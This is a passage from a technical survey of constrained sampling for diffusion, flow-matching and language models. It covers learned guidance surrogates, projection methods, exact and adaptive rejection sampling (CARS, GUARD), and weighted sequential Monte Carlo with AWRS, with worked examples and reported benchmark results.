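Graikos and colleagues use finite differences to avoid differentiating the denoising network, running it on two slightly different inputs instead. Their method still requires the direction in which the clean image should change, and for nonlinear constraints they get this by differentiating the constraint. It therefore saves computation but doesn't make a black-box check usable.

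### Learned surrogates

Instead of estimating h afresh at every step, one can train a network to predict it. The training data are clean samples x from the base model, each with the result of its check and a noisy version z. The network h_ψ learns by minimizing

E[(h_ψ(z, t) − 1[x ∈ C])²],

where t is the noise level. The best prediction of a yes/no result under squared error is its probability, so the minimizer is h. During sampling, the derivative of log h_ψ supplies the guidance and no further checks are necessary. Ouyang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the soft version, where the network predicts the average of exp(r(x)/β) for a score r, and they note that r needn't be differentiable.

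Collecting N training samples takes N checks, and each result can be reused at every noise level by adding different amounts of noise to the sample. The bias depends on the training data and the network. The sampler divides the slope of h_ψ by its value, so small errors in h_ψ can cause large errors in the guidance. In the Gaussian example, suppose the network learned h(z) + 0.001 · sin(10z). The prediction would never be off by more than 0.001, but at z = 0 the guidance would be 6.5 instead of 2.2.

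Such errors can be visible in images. When Ouyang and colleagues guided an image model by differentiating an image-quality scorer, weak guidance had little effect and strong guidance produced artifacts. They trained a separate guidance network with an extra term that matches its gradients to preferred images. They report results comparable to fine-tuning, with at least 60% less computation, for models that generate an image in one step.

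If no training sample is feasible, every label is zero, so the network learns to predict zero everywhere and log h_ψ is undefined. Feasible examples from another source would provide positive labels, but the network would learn h for a different distribution.

A surrogate can also replace the check itself. Zampini and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Mickey Mouse, which they treated as protected by copyright, from Jerry, the mouse in *Tom and Jerry*. They used a balanced set of 8,000 images for both the classifier and the image model. Steering with the classifier's gradients reduced the share of images showing Mickey from 33% to 10%, roughly what they expected from the classifier's accuracy. An image that satisfies the surrogate can still fail the real check, so the sampler has to run the real check before returning an image.

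### Projection onto the feasible set

Projecting a sample onto the nearest feasible point can work without a gradient if the structure of the constraint is known. Zampini and colleagues generated images of porous materials in which a fixed number of pixels had to be dark (below zero). The count has no useful gradient because small changes to most pixels don't affect it. But the projection is simple: the program sorts the pixels by brightness and moves those closest to zero across the threshold until the count is right. With this projection inside the sampler, no image missed the target porosity by more than 10%, compared with 68.4% of images from a model that received the target as a text prompt. A black-box check would show whether the count was right but not which pixels to change.

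Many samplers project onto the feasible set after every step, so they apply a constraint meant for clean outputs to states that are still mostly noise. These early corrections can determine where the output ends up. In *HardFlow*, Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) call constraining the whole path overly restrictive. They instead plan the path so that only its endpoint must be feasible.

Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Generation for Hard-Constrained Systems*, project a prediction of the clean sample instead. They use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a learned velocity v carries noise u₀ at time 0 to a clean sample at time 1. Each step of their method, ECI, has three parts. It extrapolates from the current state u_t to a clean prediction u_t + (1 − t)v, corrects the prediction to satisfy the constraint, and interpolates back to

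u_t′ = (1 − t′)u₀ + t′ · (corrected prediction).

If the constraint fixes the starting values of a physical simulation, the correction overwrites the generated starting values with the required ones. On a grid with 100 points in space and 100 in time, these are only 1% of the values, so ECI can repeat extrapolation, correction and interpolation within one sampling step to spread their influence to the rest of the grid. Cheng and colleagues avoid gradients but assume that a correction procedure is already available.

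Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-Aware Generation*, loosen the constraint early in sampling and tighten it later. For a random noise vector Z, they treat u_t/t − (1 − t)Z/t as a possible clean sample and require it to be feasible with at least probability α. If the constraint is a · x ≤ b and Z is standard Gaussian, this becomes

a · u_t / t ≤ b − ((1 − t)/t) · ‖a‖ · Φ⁻¹(α).

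Liang and colleagues keep α below one half before t = 1, so Φ⁻¹(α) is negative and the limit is higher than b. For example, with ‖a‖ = 1, t = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the limit is b + 0.67. At t = 1 the extra allowance disappears and the sample must satisfy the original constraint. The method needs derivatives for nonlinear constraints, and Liang and colleagues leave black-box simulators to future work.

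The comparison uses a two-dimensional problem with a known target distribution. The base distribution mixes two Gaussians, centred at (0, −1) with weight 0.3 and at (2, 1) with weight 0.7. Feasible points lie on one of two vertical lines, where the first coordinate is −1 or 1. Conditioning on a narrow band around the lines gives the left line about 23% of the probability. The table shows each method's error in this share and its Wasserstein distance from the target.

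| Method | Wasserstein distance | Error in the share of each line |
|---|---|---|
| Projection after every step | 1.026 | 0.231 |
| ECI | 2.695 | 0.152 |
| Projection of the final sample only | 0.671 | 0.080 |
| Chance-constrained flow matching | 0.412 | 0.025 |

About 15% of the base model's samples are closer to the left line, so projecting only the final samples puts 15% of them on that line instead of 23%. Projecting from the start does worse because the initial noise is centred midway between the lines, so about half the samples go to each line before the model has had much influence. The chance-constrained method comes closest to the target, but Liang and colleagues have no proof that the method converges to it.

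Distortion varies between tasks. For a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes substances that spread and react, Liang and colleagues found that projecting after every step raised the error in the average solution from 0.053 with no constraint to 0.081. Their own method had an error of 0.033. For a fluid-flow problem, projecting after every step reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.10, while an extension of ECI increased it to 0.17.

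Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's Predict-Project-Renoise adjusts the noisy state until the denoising network's prediction satisfies the constraint, then adds fresh noise to the prediction and repeats. Adjusting the prediction through the network avoids the jumps that direct projection can cause. In a test on a chaotic wave equation, where each solution had to match nonlinear measurements at three moments, the method satisfied the constraint in 82.7% of samples, compared with 1.0% for the best of six other methods.

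Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's projection differentiates both the constraint and the network, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't apply directly to black-box checks. In their two-dimensional tests, their method achieved 79.0% feasibility, compared with 31.6% for the next best method, but fidelity hardly differed. They measured fidelity by how thoroughly generated samples mixed with samples from the target, where 0.5 indicates a match. Their method and one competitor both scored 0.375, and another scored 0.373.

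The projection replaces a random draw that would give the correct distribution. In the ideal procedure, the sampler draws a feasible clean sample from those that could have produced z, adds noise to return it to z's noise level, and repeats. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that the noisy states then converge to the distribution they would have under the conditional target.

A yes/no check is enough for this ideal draw, because the sampler can repeatedly complete z with the base model until a result passes. This takes 1/h(z) attempts on average, or 428 at z = 0 in the Gaussian example. The feasible value it finds is typically about 2.2, and adding noise to that value gives a new z around 2.2, where h is about 0.1, so the next success takes about ten attempts.

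## Rejection sampling and its adaptive versions

In rejection sampling, the sampler draws a complete output from the base model, runs the check and starts again from scratch if the output fails. The first output that passes is an exact sample from the conditional target.

To see why, take any feasible output x. The sampler returns x on attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^{k−1}, and attempt k produces x, which has probability p(x). Summing over k gives

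p(x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) / Z = p_C(x).

Rejection sampling takes 1/Z draws on average. In the two-branch example, where Z is 0.099, that is about 10 draws, but about half of runs finish within seven and 4% need more than 30. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out that no fixed number of attempts guarantees a feasible output.

The proof requires only samples from the base model and a yes-or-no result from the check. The sampler never computes p(x) or Z, so it works for masked and continuous diffusion models, where p(x) is hard to compute. *Probabilistic divide-and-conquer* (2014) states the same principle for any event with positive probability. If Z is zero, the sampler never stops.

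With a graded check, rejection sampling can produce exact samples from the soft version of the target by accepting each draw with probability exp(−βV(x)). It then always accepts feasible outputs and sometimes accepts near misses. This saves few draws if most failures are severe violations. In the two-branch example with a yes/no check and β = 5, the average number of draws falls only from 10.1 to 9.5.

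If the user has a prefix check, the sampler can abandon a draw as soon as its prefix fails. This saves tokens but doesn't reduce the number of attempts, and the sampler still has to restart from the first token after each failure. Redrawing only the last token until one passes would be equivalent to local masking and have the same bias. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) rejects single tokens but corrects the bias with importance weights.

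### Limits on the number of attempts

In practice the sampler has to give up at some point. With a limit of M attempts, it finds a feasible output with probability

1 − (1 − Z)^M.

In the two-branch example, 10 attempts yield at least one valid sample 65% of the time, and 45 attempts do so 99% of the time. For the SQLite files, where Z is about 0.4%, 100 attempts do so only 33% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 1,150 attempts. For small Z, reaching 99% takes about 4.6/Z attempts.

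Limiting the sampler to M attempts doesn't bias its feasible outputs. An accepted draw follows the conditional target regardless of which attempt produced it, so a sampler that reports failure after M unsuccessful attempts is still exact whenever it returns a sample. If it instead returns its last infeasible draw, its output is feasible with the success probability above, and its total variation distance from the target is one minus that probability.

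Some systems might switch to local masking if the last allowed attempt fails. This ensures that every output satisfies the constraint but brings back part of the bias. With a limit of 10 attempts in the two-branch example, 35% of outputs would come from masking. About 38% of all outputs would then start with A, compared with 9% under the target and 90% under masking alone.

A limit on total tokens or running time biases the results toward short outputs. Suppose each attempt gives an infeasible output of 10 tokens with probability 0.8, a feasible one of 10 tokens with probability 0.1, and a feasible one of 100 tokens with probability 0.1. Under the target distribution, each feasible output has probability 1/2. If the sampler stops after 100 tokens in total, it can return the long output only on its first attempt, but it can return the short one on any of up to ten attempts. About 82% of the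 outputs it returns are then short. Running many attempts in parallel and keeping whichever passes first has a similar effect.

### Storing prefixes that have failed

Plain rejection can draw the same invalid output repeatedly. Adaptive rejection sampling records failures and excludes them from later draws. Mansinghka, Roy and colleagues (2009), in *Exact and Approximate Sampling by Systematic Stochastic Search*, introduced a version for discrete distributions with many variables. It uses ideas from search algorithms such as A* and builds exact samples over all the variables from exact samples over subsets of them.

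Parys and colleagues adapt the idea to language models in Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS). Their sampler keeps a set W of known invalid prefixes. For every prefix s, let ĥ(s) be the probability that the base model, continuing from s, avoids every prefix in W. This is 0 if s begins with a prefix in W, and 1 if no continuation of s leads to one. Otherwise, it is the average of ĥ(sv) over the possible next tokens v, as for h. Since W contains only some of the invalid prefixes, ĥ is never below h, and it moves closer to h as W grows.

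To draw an output, CARS picks each token with probability p(v | s) · ĥ(sv) / ĥ(s). As with the exact rule, the intermediate factors cancel, so each output x that avoids W has probability p(x) / ĥ(empty). The sampler then checks the finished output and returns it only if it is feasible.

When the sampler adds a prefix to W, it sets ĥ to 0 for that prefix, then updates ĥ for each shorter prefix leading to it, working back to the start. If ĥ(sv) falls by δ, ĥ(s) falls by p(v | s) · δ. CARS stores the values in a trie, a tree in which each node is a prefix and its children extend it by one token. An update therefore changes only the nodes on the path from the new prefix to the root.

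In the grammar of digits and plus signs, suppose the sampler draws an output that begins with 0++. In Parys and colleagues' example, the first token is 0 with probability 0.45, 1 with probability 0.25, and an invalid token, such as +, with probability 0.3. After 0, the next token is + with probability 0.45 and an invalid token with probability 0.55, so the end marker has probability 0. After 0+, the next token is another + with probability 0.45.

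Plain adaptive rejection adds only 0++ to W, which removes a probability of

0.45 · 0.45 · 0.45 ≈ 0.091.

CARS also adds every invalid token that the model could have chosen on the way to 0++. It removes

0.3 + 0.45 · 0.55 + 0.45 · 0.45 · 0.45 ≈ 0.639.

Passing the changes back through the trie gives the same totals:

| Prefix | ĥ before the draw | ĥ after plain adaptive rejection | ĥ after CARS |
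|---|---|---|---|
| 0++ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0+ | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Empty | 1 | 0.909 | 0.361 |

The probability that the next draw is feasible is Z / ĥ(empty). Whatever the value of Z, this draw multiplies that probability by 1.1 under plain adaptive rejection and by 2.8 under CARS. CARS makes the same kind of update after a successful draw, because a valid output also passes through positions where the model could have chosen an invalid token.

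The difference is larger with a real vocabulary. On one program-writing task, the grammar allowed only one of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 128,256 tokens as the first token. The model assigned 27.7% of its probability to "(set" and 8.0% to "(check", which are valid commands elsewhere in the same language. CARS can rule out all 128,255 invalid first tokens with one query to the grammar, while plain adaptive rejection has to draw each one once to rule it out.

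### Why the samples remain exact

No feasible output begins with a prefix in W, so CARS never removes a feasible output. Each draw returns a feasible output x with probability p(x) / ĥ(empty), and the divisor is the same for every x. Discarding the infeasible draws therefore leaves the conditional target, p(x) / Z. This holds whatever W contains, so even the first sample is exact, and later samples don't depend on earlier ones.

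ASAp, the corrected form of masking, updates ĥ as CARS does but never discards an output. In the two-branch example, suppose the first draw starts with A and fails. Both methods lower ĥ(A) to 0.01 and start the next draw with A about 8.3% of the time. After B, ASAp forces the feasible ending, so A's share of its outputs is 8.3%. CARS samples the ending from the model and rejects the one in ten draws starting with B that fail, which raises A's share to the correct 9.1%.

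In this example, CARS needs about two draws on average to produce its first sample, compared with ten for plain rejection. This reduction depends on a prefix check ruling out all the invalid endings after A at once.

Parys and colleagues prove that the acceptance rate, Z / ĥ(empty), never falls, because adding prefixes to W can only lower ĥ(empty). The rate would reach 1 if W covered all the invalid outputs. They also prove that the expected probability removed by each draw never increases from one draw to the next. Early draws therefore tend to help most, and once recent draws have removed little, the user can stop updating the trie and keep sampling from it. The samples remain exact, because the proof of exactness doesn't require W to be complete.

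Stopping early also saves memory. With Llama's vocabulary, each trie node takes about 751 KB. The trie grows more slowly than the number of samples because later draws often revisit known prefixes. In two sets of tasks, ten times as many samples made it only 2.6 to 3.4 times as large. Median memory use across the benchmark runs was 431 MB, but one planning task needed 285 GB. Parys and colleagues estimate that freezing that task's trie after 100 samples would have limited it to about 2.5 GB while keeping at least 70% of the eventual gain in acceptance.

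The prefix check can miss invalid prefixes without affecting exactness. If it is too slow at some position, the sampler can skip it there and reject a few more outputs later. But if the check wrongly rejects a prefix that has a feasible completion, the sampler can no longer draw any output that begins with that prefix.

### Constraints that fail only at the end

CARS gains little without a prefix check. If the user can only test finished outputs, each rejection removes only one string. For the 2^20 equally likely strings with one feasible answer, avoiding repeats halves the average number of draws. A long text usually has such a small probability that removing it makes no noticeable difference.

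A prefix check helps just as little when invalid outputs look valid until near the end. Parys and colleagues give the example of a constraint that requires a particular token at position 20. Suppose the model picks each of 20 letters uniformly from ten, and the last letter must be "a". There are 10^19 possible 19-letter beginnings, and each draw reveals the invalid endings of only one. After a million draws, CARS still accepts about 10% of outputs, the same as plain rejection. Local masking needs only one draw, and it is exact here because every beginning has the same probability of a valid completion.

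The acceptance rate can also stay low if the model almost never writes what the constraint requires. In one SQLite test, every file had to contain a command that set a timeout, and the prompt had no example of one. Plain rejection accepted none of 2,000 samples, and CARS accepted fewer than 0.1%. Parys and colleagues recommend approximate methods in such cases. For their main comparison, they replaced this requirement with one the models could meet more often.

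### Training a separate proposal

A trie stores each prefix separately, so it can't apply information about one prefix to a similar one, whereas a neural network can. In GUARD, Kim and colleagues train a second model, a′, to propose outputs, then reject any that fail the constraint check. The base model stays unchanged and still defines the target distribution.

Let A be the acceptance rate, the probability that a draw from a′ is feasible. By the same proof as for plain rejection, GUARD's outputs follow

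q(x) = a′(x) · 1[x ∈ C] / A.

This equals the conditional target only if a′(x) / p(x) is the same for every feasible x. CARS meets this condition because its trie scales the probabilities of all feasible outputs equally. A trained network generally doesn't meet it, so GUARD guarantees feasibility but only approximates the target.

The approximation error and the cost are linked. For feasible x, a′(x) = A · q(x), and therefore

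log [p_C(x) / a′(x)] = log [p_C(x) / q(x)] − log A.

Averaging over the conditional target gives

KL(p_C ‖ a′) = KL(p_C ‖ q) − log A.

The first term on the right measures how far the accepted outputs are from the target, and −log A grows as the acceptance rate A falls. Neither term can be negative, so making KL(p_C ‖ a′) small limits both. For example, if this divergence is 1 nat, the acceptance rate is at least 37% and the accepted outputs are at most 1 nat from the target.

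When the proposal is the base model, the outputs have no bias and the whole divergence comes from rejected draws. In the two-branch example, this divergence is −log 0.099, or 2.31 nats. Suppose instead that the proposal a′ starts with A or B with equal probability and writes the feasible ending 90% of the time after each. It needs only 1.1 draws per output, and the total divergence falls to 0.49 nats. But 0.39 nats of this is bias, since half of the accepted outputs start with A instead of the correct 9%.

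Kim and colleagues train a′ to minimize KL(p_C ‖ a′). Because the base model produces so few feasible outputs to learn from, they draw from the current a′ and change its parameters in the direction

[p(x) · 1[x ∈ C] / (Ẑ · a′(x))] · ∇ log a′(x),

where Ẑ is a running estimate of Z. The fraction is an importance weight. It is zero for infeasible outputs and large for feasible ones that a′ produces too rarely. As a′ improves, more of its draws pass and training speeds up. Since the weight contains p(x), this training requires a model that can compute it, such as an autoregressive one.

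Hardly any draws pass at the start, so Kim and colleagues first prompt the base model with a sentence such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", keep the outputs that pass, and fine-tune a′ on them without the prompt. The weighted training then reduces the bias that the prompt introduced.

They tested GUARD in 2024 on the two tasks already mentioned, in which Gemma-2B had to include "amazing" in a short text and GPT-2 had to write a very positive ending for a story with a negative opening.

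| | Text with "amazing" | Story with positive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate of the base model | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Acceptance rate of the trained proposal | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Average draws per feasible output | 435 before, 2.4 after | 200 before, 3.3 after |
| Draws used in training | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Self-BLEU of the target (five-token sequences) | 0.032 | 0.337 |
| Self-BLEU with GUARD | 0.040 | 0.344 |
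| Self-BLEU with prompting and rejection | 0.156 | 0.554 |

GUARD's Self-BLEU, where lower means more varied outputs, was close to the target's on both tasks. In the first task, its divergence from the target was only 0.633 nats. Kim and colleagues compared this with a sampler that samples freely from the base model and adds "amazing" as the last token if the word hasn't appeared. That sampler's divergence was 6.06 nats, almost equal to −log Z. Texts that contain the word earlier are no more likely under this sampler than under the base model, so it hardly ever produces the texts that make up most of the target.

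Training GUARD reduces the total number of draws only after about 1,850 texts in the first task and 7,600 stories in the second. Including the gradient updates that training also requires would raise these break-even points. Each new constraint needs a new proposal, so GUARD suits users who want many outputs under the same constraint. Measuring fidelity was feasible only because Z wasn't too small. Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts from Gemma-2B to collect 2,300 samples from the target.

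### Correcting the proposal's bias

A second rejection step can remove the remaining bias if p(x) ≤ M · a′(x) for every feasible x and some known constant M. The sampler then accepts each feasible draw with probability p(x) / (M · a′(x)). Each attempt therefore returns a given feasible x with probability p(x) / M, so the accepted outputs exactly follow p conditioned on the constraint.

With the proposal above for the two-branch example, M can be 0.2. The sampler accepts every feasible output that starts with B and one in ten of those that start with A. It needs about two draws on average, compared with ten from the base model, and its samples are exact.

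For long texts from neural networks, nobody knows a useful M. Quasi-rejection sampling instead picks a constant and caps the acceptance probability at 1. A larger constant brings the outputs closer to the target but rejects more of them. Kim and colleagues tried this with a deliberately poor proposal whose accepted texts had a divergence of about 2 nats from the target. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as before, and reducing it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. They compared only the position of "amazing" in the text, so the true divergence could be larger.

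The choice of training objective matters too, because rejection can't recover outputs that the proposal never produces. Kruszewski and colleagues train towards the same kind of target using a family of divergences controlled by a parameter α. As α approaches 0, the objective approaches the one GUARD uses, which heavily penalizes missing any part of the target. As α approaches 1, it approaches KL(a′ ‖ p_C), which favours concentrating on fewer answers.

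Kruszewski and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 theorems in Lean, with 256 attempts at each. At α = 0.999, the model became much more reliable on many theorems of medium difficulty, but it failed to prove many hard ones that the original model could sometimes prove. At α = 0.25, fewer theorems became easier, but only three became unsolvable. They didn't add a rejection step, but a sampler that draws until a proof passes would use all 256 attempts on an unsolved theorem and return nothing.

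Dang and colleagues build their proposals from a hidden Markov model that approximates the language model, so they don't have to train a new network for each constraint. They then weight and resample partial outputs instead of rejecting complete ones.

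## Weighting and resampling partial samples

Local masking makes nearly every output feasible but returns outputs in the wrong proportions. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by drawing several masked outputs, giving each a weight that reverses the distortion, and returning one with probability proportional to its weight.

### Importance weights for masked outputs

The importance weight of a feasible output multiplies back the factors m(s), the total probability of the allowed tokens at each prefix s, by which masking divided:

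w(x) = p(x) / q(x) = m(s₀) · m(s₁) · … · m(s_{L−1}).

The sampler already calculates every m when it rescales the allowed tokens, so the weights need no extra runs of the network. An output that breaks the constraint, for example by reaching the length limit, gets a weight of zero. The average weight over masked outputs is the feasible mass:

Σ_{x ∈ C} q(x) · p(x) / q(x) = Σ_{x ∈ C} p(x) = Z.

In the two-branch example, the forced ending has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so these are the two weights. Since 90% of masked outputs start with A, the average weight is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.099, which is Z.

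Suppose the sampler draws N masked outputs and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. The share of returned outputs that start with A then depends on N:

| Masked draws N | Returned outputs starting with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 10.0% |
| Target | 9.1% |

With one draw, the weight has no effect because there is nothing to choose between. With ten draws, there is a 35% chance that all ten start with A, and weighting can't select a branch that the sampler never drew. Rejection sampling also needs about ten draws here and its samples are exact, so weighted masking is worse for this problem.

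The comparison reverses when masking introduces little bias. In the example of 20 random letters without c, every masked output has the same weight, (2/3)^20, so a single masked draw is an exact sample, while rejection needs about 3,300 draws.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

N_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

N_eff equals N if all the weights are equal and falls to about 1 if a single weight dominates. In the two-branch example, N_eff/N approaches 0.099² / (0.9 · 0.01² + 0.1 · 0.9²), or about 12%, as N grows. A hundred masked draws are therefore worth about 12 exact samples, only slightly more than the 10 or so feasible outputs expected from a hundred unconstrained draws.

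The effective sample size can also be misleading because it depends only on the weights of the samples drawn. If all ten draws start with A, their weights are equal and N_eff is 10, its maximum, even though the branch starting with A has only 9% of the target's probability.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(p_C ‖ q). In the two-branch example this divergence is 1.8 nats, and e^1.8 is only about 6. In longer outputs, the divergence adds up over the many places where masking can go wrong.

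### Sequential Monte Carlo

If an output has five blocks and each repeats the two-branch choice independently, the divergence rises to 9 nats, and e^9 is about 8,000. The effective sample size is 0.12^5 of the draws, or about 0.003%. Under the target, 62% of outputs have branch B in all five blocks, but a set of 100 masked draws has only a 0.1% chance of containing such an output.

The weights of the first block show which draws are unpromising long before the fifth block. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses this information early. It keeps N partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

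1. Extend: draw the next token of each particle from the proposal, which here is the masked model.
2. Reweight: multiply the weight of each particle by m(s), where s is its prefix before the new token.
3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each the average weight.

Resampling tends to copy particles with large weights and drop those with small ones. The copies then continue independently. In the five-block example, if the sampler uses 100 particles and resamples after each block, each block of a returned output starts with A 10.0% of the time, as in the table above. The total variation distance from the target is below 0.05, and the sampler generates as many tokens as it would take to produce 100 complete masked outputs.

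Resampling adds noise. If the weights were equal, it would drop about 37% of the particles by chance and duplicate others, for no benefit. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/3.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes what SMC guarantees. Under mild assumptions, the distribution of a returned particle approaches the target as N grows. For any N, the average weight Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z. For finite N, however, the returned particle is biased, because the sampler chooses each particle with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, which is random. With ten draws in the two-branch example, the output starts with A 39% of the time, even though Ẑ is correct on average.

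The same estimate can be used to measure fidelity. Over many runs of the sampler, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z, and the gap between them is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the sampler's outputs from the target. With ten draws in the two-branch example, the gap is 0.60 nats and the actual divergence is 0.33 nats. Z is usually unknown, but it is the same for every sampler, so a higher average of log Ẑ means a smaller upper bound.

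### Signals before the output is complete

SMC helps only if the weights differ before generation ends. If the only check is a yes/no test on finished outputs, every partial output keeps a weight of 1, and each finished one gets 1 or 0. Resampling partial outputs then has no benefit, and picking a feasible particle at random is the same as rejection sampling with a limit of N attempts. If the particles come from a proposal other than the model, the result is ordinary importance sampling.

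To get earlier signals, the user can supply a potential φ(s), a non-negative score for each partial output. If the sampler extends prefixes with the base model, it multiplies the weight by

φ(sv) / φ(s)

after adding token v. The intermediate potentials cancel over a complete run. If φ is 1 for the empty prefix, 1 for feasible outputs and 0 for infeasible ones, each finished particle has the correct total weight whatever the values in between. The choice of φ therefore doesn't change the distribution that SMC converges to, but it strongly affects how many particles are necessary.

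The ideal potential is the completion probability h. In the two-branch example, it gives prefixes A and B weights of 0.01 and 0.9 after the first token. If the sampler also uses the exact rule as its proposal, all the weights stay equal and a single particle is enough.

A measure of how badly a partial sample violates the constraints can be used in place of h. For a logic formula, φ(s) could be exp(−βk), where k is the number of clauses that the partial assignment has already made impossible to satisfy. For a design, a simulator might return a score before the design is finished. An inaccurate score can cause SMC to drop good particles, and with few particles they may not reappear. Setting φ(s) to zero is safe only if the prefix s has no feasible completion.

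### Language models with costly checks

Lew and colleagues applied SMC to large language models. In one demonstration, the model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Under masking, it wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and could not finish the last word naturally. Masking allows the first tokens of "mortgage", and m becomes very small only at the next step. SMC can then drop this particle and copy one that avoided the word.

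They also show that the same target allows different proposals. The sampler can draw from the base model and give violating prefixes a weight of zero, or it can mask violating tokens and multiply the weight by m. Masking usually needs fewer particles because it doesn't lose any to immediate violations. Because the particles share long prefixes, the program stores the network's calculations in a tree and reuses them. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of beam search, a standard search for high-probability text.

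Loula and colleagues added checks that take too long to run on every token in the vocabulary. They put a fast grammar check in the mask and use a slower check only to reweight the particles that the sampler has already extended. If φ is the slow check, each new token multiplies the weight by

m(s) · φ(sv) / φ(s).

The slow check can run at natural break points. For Python programs, the sampler extends each particle by a whole line, then runs the complete statements on a test case and looks for errors.

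They tested this with ten particles on four tasks, using Llama 3 70B for data science and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 for the others. The molecule score is a standard measure of drug-likeness that ranges from 0 to 1, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Slow check | Base model | Masking | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a planning problem | Simulates a plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
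| Python for data science | Runs the program on a test case | 0.213 | Not used | 0.407 |
| Database queries in SQL | Matches columns to tables | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |
| Molecules in SMILES notation | Validates the partial molecule | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |

Much of this improvement comes from the extra checks, which use information that the base model and the mask lack. In the planning task, for example, the simulated plan is known to reach the correct goal. When Loula and colleagues simply reweighted finished masked outputs by the slow check, scores on three of the tasks rose considerably. Correcting for the bias of masking had a modest effect, and once the slow check was in use, this correction improved only the SQL results. Resampling improved every task except SQL.

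Resampling also reduced the number of particles needed. On three tasks, SMC with a tenth as many particles did at least as well as importance sampling, and on the planning task it did better with a fifth as many. The slow check rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

Loula and colleagues measured fidelity by running each sampler 100 times on one typical problem from each task. Outputs without the correction for masking were clearly farther from the target on all four problems. Resampling brought the distribution closer to the target on the planning and data science problems and made no significant difference on the other two. One problem per task is little evidence about the average, but the pattern agrees with the accuracy results.

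### Estimating the weight from a few checks

Calculating m exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary. Specialized software makes this practical for grammars, but a black-box prefix check might have to run 100,000 times per step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, by Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, presents adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), which avoids checking every token.

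At each step, AWRS draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token fails, the sampler removes it, rescales the others and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the distribution it would have under masking. To estimate m, the sampler then continues in the same way until a second token passes, which may be the same token again. Let r be the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n the number that failed in both rounds together. The estimate is

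m̂ = (1 − r) / (n + 1).

Suppose the valid tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and a single invalid token has the other 0.4. There are three cases:

| What happens | Probability | m̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both rounds succeed at once | 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36 | 1 |
| The invalid token comes up in the second round | 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 | 1/2 |
| The invalid token comes up in the first round | 0.4 | 0.6/2 = 0.3 |

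The average is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6, which is the true m. SMC still converges to the same target when the estimate is correct on average, although the random errors make the weights more uneven.

The number of checks depends mainly on how many invalid tokens have a high probability compared with m. The chance that the sampler draws an invalid token of probability a before its first valid token is a/(a + m). At m = 0.01, this is 98% for a token with probability 0.5, but 1% for a token with probability 0.0001. In a test on text patterns, AWRS usually checked two or three tokens per step. Token rejection without the second round took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for a mask over the whole vocabulary.

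Lipkin and colleagues compared methods on five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. AWRS ran within SMC with five particles. Of the two alternatives that weight their outputs, one drew ten outputs without constraints and kept the feasible ones, and the other ran SMC with ten particles and the base model as the proposal.

| Task | Base model | Masking (by token rejection) | Ten free draws | SMC from the base model | SMC with AWRS |
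|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.990 |

The weights helped most on the planning task, where the prefix check misses many prefixes that can no longer succeed. For molecules and text patterns, the prefix check is exact, and masking without weights scored as well as AWRS. These scores measure task success, so masking may still have distorted the proportions of the valid outputs.

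On SQL, the three weighted methods were within each other's error margins, and AWRS took 5.3 seconds per query, compared with 2.8 for ten free draws. Free draws are a reasonable choice when the base model often satisfies the constraint. On the planning task, AWRS was faster and more accurate than either alternative.

### Proposals that look ahead

Masking and AWRS both propose tokens without considering how likely a feasible ending is. A proposal that uses an estimate of h needs fewer particles, and the weights correct the estimate's errors. In the two-branch example, estimating h(A) at 0.02 instead of 0.01 raised A's share of the outputs from 9% to 17%. Weighting ten such draws lowers the share to 9.6%, compared with 39% for ten masked draws. The effective sample size is 96% of the draws with this estimate and 12% with masking.

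Dang and colleagues obtain such estimates from a hidden Markov model, which makes the completion probability computable for constraints that a finite automaton can represent. Their proposal is a compromise between the two models:

q(v | s) ∝ p(v | s)^ω · p_HMM(v | s, C)^{1−ω},

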